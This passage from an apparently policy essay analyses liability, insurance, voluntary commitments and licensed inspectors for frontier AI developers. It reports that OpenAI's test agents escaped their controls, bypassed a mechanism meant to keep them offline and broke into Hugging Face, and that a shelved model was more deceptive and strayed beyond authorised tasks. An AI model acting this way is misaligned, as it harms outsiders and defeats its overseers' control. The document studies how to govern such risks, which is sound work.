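Insurance can't make up much of the missing money. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20bn for one company. That would raise what the $50bn company can pay to $70bn, and its incentive from 5% to 7%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests ways to find more, such as a mutual insurer through which frontier developers would cover each other. A mutual would also give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. But the paper notes that limiting punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure, whereas Weil wants to expand them.

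The usual objection is that insurers can't price a risk that nobody can estimate reliably. Estimates of the yearly risk range from 0.1% to 4%, so the fair price for $20bn of cover is between $20m and $800m a year. Competition may make this worse, because the insurer that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price and win the customer.

But insurers have sometimes improved safety without being able to price the risk well. They couldn't assess the risk of cyberattacks in the 2010s either, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness with making protections such as multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer can tell that cutting test machines off from the internet lowers the chance of a disaster, even if it doesn't know what that chance is. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through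 Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical about using liability or insurance to make AI safer.

Left alone, the insurance market is unlikely to cover the worst harms. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and that more insurers are adding exclusions for AI. Trout therefore wants a law that requires developers to have cover for catastrophes only, from a specialised insurer or a mutual, and forbids them from insuring themselves. Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because companies that aren't liable for harm have no reason to insure against it. If the law required cover and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban, and private insurers would decide which models the public gets.

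### Liability, taxes and bans compared

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the best theoretical case for preferring liability when harms are uncertain. In the model, society can develop two technologies, either of which may be harmful, and research improves them in steps. Suppose each step adds 10 to a technology's value and a harmful technology does damage of 15. A harmful technology then has a net value of -5 after one step and 5 after two. Technology A has taken one step when people learn that it is harmful. They don't yet know whether technology B is harmful.

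Banning research on A is the worst response, because people keep using A as it is, at a loss of 5, and nobody can improve it. Banning the use of A prevents that loss but also rules out an improved A that would be worth having. A tax of 15 does better, because companies stop using A unless research makes it good enough to cover the tax.

Under the tax, companies still use too much of B, because the government can't easily tax a technology that nobody has shown to be harmful. Liability partly corrects this. If B has a 40% chance of being harmful, its expected damage is 6. A company that has only 10 to lose expects to pay 4, which is closer to 6 than the zero it would pay under the tax. Gans proves that liability always does at least as well as the tax in this model, even though companies can't always pay in full.

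This result depends on the damage being moderate. The company in the example can pay for two-thirds of the harm (10 out of 15), whereas the $50bn developer could pay for a twentieth. Gans accepts that the case for bans is stronger when no improvement could outweigh the damage, and that assuming courts could impose such liability at all is fairly optimistic.

Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that governments should restrict developers in advance only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. This standard allows more rules than it may seem to. For example, since the summer of 2026, a break-in by an AI agent whose test machine is connected to the internet meets all three conditions.

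### Volunteering to forestall a law

Companies sometimes accept costs that no law requires, and one reason is to stop a law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can press for regulation but must first bear the cost of organising. In this model, companies can avoid regulation by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth that cost.

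Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 40. The public would gain 60 by campaigning, so the companies have to offer restraint worth at least 60 to prevent the campaign. They will do so if restraint costs them less than the law would. The public is then no worse off than if it had campaigned, the companies are better off, and nobody spends 40 on a campaign. But if the campaign would cost 90, the threat of a law is weaker, and an offer worth 10 is enough.

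Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in American industry. They treated growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that companies facing a greater threat of regulation reduced their releases of toxic chemicals.

The public can still lose from the bargain. People may think a promise is worth 60 when it is worth 10. This mistake is easy to make with AI because outsiders can't see most of the safety work. Companies may also break their promises once the campaign ends. And the bargain protects only those who could have campaigned, which leaves out people in other countries.

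Government involvement doesn't guarantee a better bargain. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which government offers companies publicity and some technical help if they meet environmental goals. Earlier papers saw these schemes as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. Lyon shows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has blocked a tax. The White House accord of September 2026 could be either. It is a good bargain for the public only if the companies gave something up to avoid a law that had a real chance of passing.

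### Officials under the same suspicion

Officials rarely pay financially for their mistakes, but they are blamed for some of them. Suppose the public blames an official for all the harm from a product the agency approved, but notices only 5% of the benefits lost when the agency refuses one. An official who wants to avoid blame will refuse any product whose benefits are less than twenty times its harm. This distorts the official's decisions in the opposite direction from those of the $50bn company.

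Capture, by contrast, pushes officials toward leniency when the companies they oversee want it. An AI agency would be unusually exposed to capture because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. The agency would have to hire from those companies and would often lose staff back to them. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to antagonize it.

Capture can also make rules stricter, because established companies may welcome costs that their smaller rivals can't bear. On the revenue figures that Trout gives for 2025, a testing requirement that cost each developer $10m a year would have taken about a third of Mistral's revenue and a tenth of Cohere's, but less than 0.1% of the $13bn that OpenAI expected. When a large developer calls for strict rules, it is worth checking whether it also supports exemptions for small ones, like the one in California's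 SB 53, which applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500m in revenue.

Rules can favour established technology even if nobody is corrupt. In the 1950s engineers were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor. Bryan and Teodoridis recount that by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate, although people at the time didn't consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. The regulators may not deserve all the blame, since Gans traces this dominance to the reactors' use in submarines, which had already drawn private investment towards them.

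Rivalry between states also distorts rules. If a state would bear the whole cost of a rule, in lost jobs and taxes, but receive only a tenth of the protection, it will pass the rule only when the total benefit is more than ten times the cost. A state with no AI companies is tempted to be too strict, because people elsewhere would bear most of the cost. National governments that fear falling behind a foreign rival have the same reason to be lenient as the first state.

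### What the lawsuits against OpenAI can reach

The lawsuits that American states brought in 2026 tested both liability and officials. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of these eight have Republican attorneys general. None of these states is home to OpenAI, as the account of rivalry would predict, but California, its home state, also sued in November.

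The October suits rely on consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Liability works fairly well for this kind of harm because the victims are identifiable and the company can pay. The payments can also be large. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18bn settlement in August 2026 over harm to teenagers from social media. However, many of the states had been suing Meta since 2023, and the safety measures it accepted don't bind its competitors.

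The threat of liability may change a company's behavior before a court rules. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued, though it may have planned to do so anyway. The watchdog Common Sense Media later found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

California's suit against OpenAI is about external harm from the attack on Hugging Face in July. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

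Ordinary damages would do little here, because Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, and any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had seen misleading claims about safety, the total would be $5bn. The law could therefore punish OpenAI far more for what it told its customers than for endangering everyone else.

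According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The investigation has already been useful here too, because Bonta's office subpoenaed the company, which neither customers nor invited evaluators can do.

The states' most important demand is that OpenAI change how it works. California argues that the company's practices are a public nuisance, a claim that would let a judge order it to change them before a catastrophe happens. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the October suits go further and seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted this would be running something close to prior approval for a single company, without an agency's technical staff or any power over OpenAI's competitors.

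## Checking whether voluntary commitments are kept

While several states were suing OpenAI, the federal government chose to rely on companies' promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 asks AI companies to control their models and have outsiders check the controls, but sets no penalty for a company that does neither. Companies in other industries have sometimes kept such promises, but have also used them to look better than they were.

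### What a voluntary scheme needs

A voluntary scheme needs promises specific enough that someone could show a company had broken one. Someone outside the company has to check whether it keeps its promises, and a company that breaks one has to lose something. The scheme also needs to have few free riders, meaning companies that benefit from its good name, or take business from its members, without bearing its costs.

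The check and the penalty work together. Let *c* be the cost of keeping a promise, *q* the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and *L* what the company loses if they do. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when

c < q × L

Suppose a company has committed to holding back risky models, and holding one back would cost it $500m. If outsiders would discover a breach only one time in ten, the company has a financial reason to keep its commitment only if it expects to lose more than $5bn when caught. If inspectors would discover a breach eight times in ten, an expected loss of more than $625m when caught is enough.

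These companies could lose $5bn. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and $5bn is a quarter of one per cent of $2 trillion. A slight loss of investor confidence would therefore be a large enough penalty if investors found out about the breach and cared, but it isn't obvious that they would care. Two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

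A scheme can also attract the companies with the worst records, because they have the most to gain from a respectable label. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and Lenox (2004) discusses it in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*.

### How chemical companies kept their promise

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such programmes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider untrustworthy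 or inherently unsafe. Much of the public now considers AI untrustworthy or inherently unsafe too.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together included over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could choose by how much, and a programme to save office paper could in principle count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but for at least the first eight years it expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes.

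King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members. American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government since 1987, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

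Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members then improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which in effect uses only companies that joined or left after 1990, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, and so looked dirtier. But none of the tests showed that members improved faster because of the programme.

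Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade, and fell faster after 1990 than before. But members were improving no faster than they had before the programme, so the acceleration came from companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to those companies. An official who looked only at members' falling emissions would have wrongly declared Responsible Care a success. Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI, because models may become safer for reasons unrelated to any pledge.

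The association had a legal reason to be lenient, because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. AI developers who agreed to penalise one another for releasing models too early might face the same limits, so someone else may have to impose the penalties.

Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already pointed out the programme's collective action problems. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry telling its critics that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included checks by third parties. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes all rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, judge compliance clearly and impartially, and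 have a forum in which to change their own rules.

### Why the nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. A bad grade embarrasses the plant's chief executive in front of their peers and can raise the plant's insurance premium. US law also requires all operators to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, so each has a financial reason to want the others inspected properly.

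INPO is backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they discuss, considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and calls the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because serious accidents are rare and the commission was regulating the same plants.

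| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific promises | Activities, but no required results | Detailed standards for running a plant | Mostly general aims |
| Outside check | None required | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | Promised, but nobody has defined an auditor |
| Cost of a breach | Gentle pressure | Higher premiums, or closure by the regulator | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit |
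| Free riders | Over 1,300 companies outside the scheme | Hardly any | Few at the frontier, but some of them abroad |

AI resembles nuclear power in having only a few leading companies, all of which suffer if one has an accident. This should make it easier to agree on a standard and to notice who is ignoring it. But regulation reduced competition among nuclear operators, so a company lost little by shutting a reactor for repairs or telling the others about a mistake. An AI developer that took a model offline to fix it, or told its rivals about a mistake, could lose customers to them within weeks.

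In most other respects AI is closer to the chemical industry. Companies set their own targets, and no public body is prepared to close a developer that fails an inspection. But the chemical industry had a public record of harmful releases from every large facility, including those whose owners did not belong to the scheme, and AI has no equivalent.

### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

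In 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and nine more signed on later. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased weights and to report what their models can and can't do. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

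The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies scored well on promises that were easy to keep or helped sell the product. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of those make no models that produce either.

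The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros, three scores of 67% and two lower scores on a three-point scale, the average can't be higher than 17%.) Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

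A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. A high score can also mislead. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI had the highest score, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

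The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. They suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because those companies were already working roughly as the commitments describe.

For a 2024 review in *MIT Technology Review*, which Wang and colleagues discuss, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven companies what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting, which fits the later scores fairly well.

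### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's shelved model

In 2023 Anthropic made the most demanding promise a developer can make, which was to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

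On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the statement's organisers also cite the abandoned commitment. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signatories probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

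Anthropic is right that a lone pause could let a less careful developer take the lead, but this was also true in 2023, when it promised to pause. The main difference in 2026 was probably that a pause had become much more expensive. Anthropic announced the change, which is better than secretly breaking the promise, but a promise that lasts only until it becomes expensive to keep offers little protection against a catastrophe. A promise to pause if named competitors also pause would be easier to keep.

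OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 is better evidence for self-regulation. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

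OpenAI shelved the model under unusual pressure, though. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and Florida was already suing it. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report, published the day after news of the shelved model, that months before the first break-ins OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company. If the report is correct, OpenAI acted on warnings under public scrutiny after ignoring earlier ones when few people were watching.

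The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need both models' test results to know whether the new model met the standard the old one failed, or whether OpenAI had changed the standard.

### When promises work better than rules

The theoretical case for voluntary commitments is serious, and it depends on uncertainty. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model developers racing to dominate a field with AI. Each developer can go its own way or join a binding agreement to act safely, and either the other developers or an institution punishes any that join and then break the agreement. In this model, the arrangement benefits society in every short race considered, whereas regulation can be excessive.

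A hypothetical race shows how this can happen. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both take precautions, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 50. If only one skips precautions, it is certain to win and the other gets nothing. The prize is then worth 150 because it arrives sooner, but an accident may destroy it. If both skip precautions, each again has an even chance of winning.

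| What one developer expects | If the accident risk is 10% | If the accident risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both take precautions | 50 | 50 |
| Both skip them | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| It skips them and its rival doesn't | 135 | 75 |

A rule that required precautions would leave the two developers worse off by a combined 35 if the risk is 10%, but better off by a combined 25 if it is 50%. A government that doesn't know the risk could easily make the wrong choice. Developers that do know it would make the right choice in both cases, rejecting a joint agreement at 10% and signing one at 50%.

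Developers will keep the agreement only if there is a penalty for cheating. At a risk of 50%, a developer that signs and then cheats expects a payoff of 75 instead of 50, so the penalty must exceed 25. Without a penalty, both developers cheat and each expects 37.5. Han and colleagues assume that somebody will impose such a penalty, so their result supports agreements like INPO's far more than promises like Responsible Care's.

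The example also assumes that an accident hurts only the developers. Suppose outsiders would lose 500. At a risk of 10%, a race without precautions is still worth 135 to the two developers, but outsiders lose an expected 50. The total is 85, less than the 100 that precautions would bring. The developers would still refuse to sign, because each expects 67.5 from the race and only 50 from the agreement. They would also refuse at a true risk of 50% if they believed it was 10%. Voluntary agreements are therefore most promising for harms that developers understand well and would bear themselves, such as a hosted model annoying its paying customers.

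### What the White House Accord requires

The accord takes up two pages, one of which is for signatures. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

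1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, including its potential for cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm. The company should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

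The accord asks for an outside auditor and gives named directors the job of responding. This is an important improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. A director who has received a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later, which could matter in a lawsuit.

The accord is weaker on the other conditions. It doesn't say how dangerous a model must be before a company should hold it back, so an auditor can confirm that controls exist without checking whether they are strict enough. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. OpenAI, for instance, had a mechanism to keep its models off the internet, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack bypassed it.

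Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an independent auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of the audit, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system.

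Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5m and finds serious faults at one company in three, while a superficial one costs $0.5m and never finds any. Both satisfy the accord, so a developer in a hurry has a strong reason to buy the superficial one. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, makes the related point that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

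A company that ignores the accord faces only moral pressure. That pressure depends on somebody finding out, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies report publicly on what they had done, for example six months after making a commitment. They also wanted commitments to fit each company's business, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has signed the same text as OpenAI.

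Free riding is a moderate problem. Six signatories cover much of the American frontier, but Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, are missing, as are all Chinese developers.

### The law that might follow

The accord mentions that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Among its supporters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns more generally that temporary voluntary measures can last for a decade without making anyone accountable.

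A credible threat of legislation could partly substitute for a penalty, since companies sometimes restrain themselves to forestall a law. But the threat looked weak on the day of the signing. According to press reports, a Republican senator blocked a bill for mandatory reviews that day. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) confirms that Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act that Tuesday, 29 September. Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office.

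Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so the episode doesn't show that most senators opposed the bill. But the companies could reasonably conclude from other evidence that Congress would not soon punish them for a weak accord. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes how the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, stood beside Trump and the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

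### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. This promise usefully adds to the White House Accord, because a warning about one company's escaped agents could help the others check their test machines.

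The Paris Call is weaker on outside checks because it promises independent testing only "where appropriate". It also sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Some governments have signed it, but the United States and China, the two that matter most for frontier AI, have not.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call, Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. When there are several pledges, a company can choose the one with the weakest requirements and still tell the public it has made a commitment. A government could reduce this problem by asking every developer to meet the stricter term of each pledge, which here would mean a compulsory outside audit and shared alerts.

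### Signs that a commitment is failing

A government that relies on the accord should decide in advance what would make it stop doing so. The accord has no deadlines, so the government could set one, such as 29 September 2027. By then, each of the six companies should be able to name its auditor, state what the auditor examined and describe the faults found and fixed. A company that can't do this after a year has probably not kept its promise.

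Other warning signs could appear sooner:

- **A company weakens a promise just before it would have to act on it.** Companies will sometimes have good reasons to revise a policy, but they should be able to give those reasons before they know which model the change will affect.
- **Outsiders discover incidents that the company kept quiet about.** California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents.
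- **Auditors never find anything serious, or lose their contracts when they do.** Desai considers an unwelcome finding to be the real test of an auditor's independence.
- **No company ever delays a release.** If a working standard would stop one model in ten, there is only a 12% chance that twenty releases in a row would all pass. A long run of approvals should therefore raise suspicion, unless there is separate evidence that the models have become safer.

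By the last of these signs, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts in favour of its own policy, but it isn't much evidence about the accord, which didn't exist at the time.

The most informative test would be to check, as King and Lenox did, whether companies that sign do better than companies that don't. With so few frontier developers, the comparison would be rough, and it would have to allow for differences in how capable their models are. It would also need comparable incident records from both groups. King and Lenox had such records only because federal law required factories to report their emissions, whether or not their owners had made a commitment. Without a similar duty for AI developers, a government could rely on the accord for years without learning whether it had prevented any break-ins.

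## Using private inspectors licensed by government

The White House Accord calls for AI companies to hire independent auditors, but anyone can claim to be one. A government could instead decide who qualifies as an inspector, remove those who do the job badly, and let the rest design the tests. This approach appeals to people who think that officials know too little to write good rules for AI and that companies gain too much from weak ones. But it would be difficult for the government to judge the inspectors.

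### A compulsory scheme and an optional one

Hadfield and Clark call their version "regulatory markets". As in Hadfield and Freedman's scheme, private regulators compete for licences by showing how they would achieve an outcome that government has set. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Every company in the field must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator can impose requirements on its clients and collect fines, while the government keeps checking the results.

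The most detailed example is about biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier model developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find out how people could misuse them. To get a licence, the company would have to provide "high confidence" that even skilled attackers couldn't get a model to help them make certain toxins. An expert group at the licensing agency would decide what counts as high confidence, and would revise that standard as it saw how the first licensees performed.

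Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme for AI developers. A commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards and audit its members once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort suits over harm caused by users misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

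Under this safe harbour, a developer would still be liable if its model escaped during internal use and harmed outsiders, so the scheme would not have protected OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Developers could also still be sued under consumer protection law, which eight states used to sue OpenAI in October 2026. Ball would also accept weaker versions, such as one where the protection stops at $500m of property damage, or one where courts presume that a certified developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise.

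| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No |
| What do they get? | A choice of inspector | A safe harbour for users' misuse |
| Who sets the goal? | Government | Mostly the private bodies, within a law aimed at injury and loss of property |
| What can government revoke? | The inspector's licence | The inspector's licence, and with it the legal protection of all its clients |
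| What discourages lenient inspection? | Government checks of the results | Each client's fear that another client's accident will cost it its protection |

The two proposals respond to uncertainty differently. Hadfield and Clark want government to set the outcomes it requires before anyone knows how to achieve them. A law that names a particular test soon goes out of date, but one that requires an outcome, such as "no help with toxins", does not. Private regulators would also have a reason to invest in new methods, because meeting the target more cheaply would win them customers. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would develop such methods itself.

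Ball thinks that nobody yet knows which standards work, so several private bodies should try different ones. They would inspect whole companies rather than single models, because developers now update models almost weekly. In Ball's view, a single public regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including doctors and lawyers. Ball considers courts no better, because judges and juries without expertise would write the first real standards, and only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims.

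Because joining is optional, the scheme would also compete with ordinary lawsuits, and Ball regards this as a market test of the two. However, the test would show only which option suits the companies. If every developer joined, we would learn that they found certification cheaper than being sued, but the public might still be less safe.

Hadfield and Clark also rely on competition, but they say inspectors would compete on cost rather than quality because the licence guarantees quality. The licence can do this only if the government can measure quality. If it can't, the cheapest inspector will probably be the one that inspects least.

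### How to pay for careful inspection

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models inspectors who can save money by being careless. It starts from the same kind of race between two developers as Han and colleagues' model of voluntary agreements. In its main example, the prize is worth 100, precautions cost 1, a developer that skips them works 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

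Without inspection, each developer expects a payoff of 49 if both are careful, but a developer that cheats while its rival is careful expects 60, which is 40% of 150. Both therefore cheat, and each expects only 30.

A careful inspector catches a cheat 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe developer, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of winning. Cheating on a careful rival is then worth 44. That is less than 49, so careful inspection is enough to make both developers take precautions. (The paper's payoff table omits the speed advantage from one entry. These figures restore it, because the paper's own thresholds require it.)

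The inspector first chooses how much to invest, and the developers can see its choice. Careful inspection costs 1 more than careless inspection, which catches nobody. The government can't tell careful inspection from careless inspection in advance, but it has 1.2 to spend for each company inspected. The table shows what an inspector earns if developers behave under a careful inspector and cheat under a careless one.

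| What the government pays | Careful inspector | Careless inspector |
|---|---|---|
| A flat fee | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each cheat caught | −1 | 0 |
| A fee that it takes back if the inspector misses a cheat | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee doesn't give an inspector a reason to be careful, because the inspector keeps it either way and carelessness still costs 1 less. A bounty that the government pays only when an inspector catches a cheat doesn't help either, however large it is, because developers don't cheat under a careful inspector, so a careful inspector never earns it.

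The third payment, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", rewards the inspector for preventing cheating. If careful inspection costs *k* more, and a careless inspector would still catch each cheat with probability *m*, the fee *g* has to satisfy

g > k / (1 − m²)

*m* is squared because a careless inspector keeps its fee only if it happens to catch both developers. With *k* = 1 and *m* = 0, any fee above 1 is enough. If careless inspectors caught half the cheats (*m* = 0.5), the fee would have to be above 1.33.

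The formula holds only if the government always finds out when an inspector has missed something. If it finds out only one time in four, a careless inspector that catches nobody would keep its fee three times in four, and the fee would have to be above 4 for careful inspection to pay. At the paper's fee of 1.2, the government would need to discover at least 83% of the failures. That would be hard for a government that turned to private inspectors because it lacked expertise.

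A government could often discover that an inspector had passed an unsafe developer when the harm leaves a victim who may complain, such as a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into. But after an epidemic, the government would have the same trouble as a court in tracing the harm to a model. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a public body that monitors AI companies independently, and they see licensed inspectors as an addition to public regulation.

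They also warn against unintentionally rewarding inspectors for exposing unsafe companies. If a reputation for doing so wins inspectors new work, they have a reason to exaggerate what they find, and inspectors that quietly prevent trouble may lose business.

### If the risk may be worth taking

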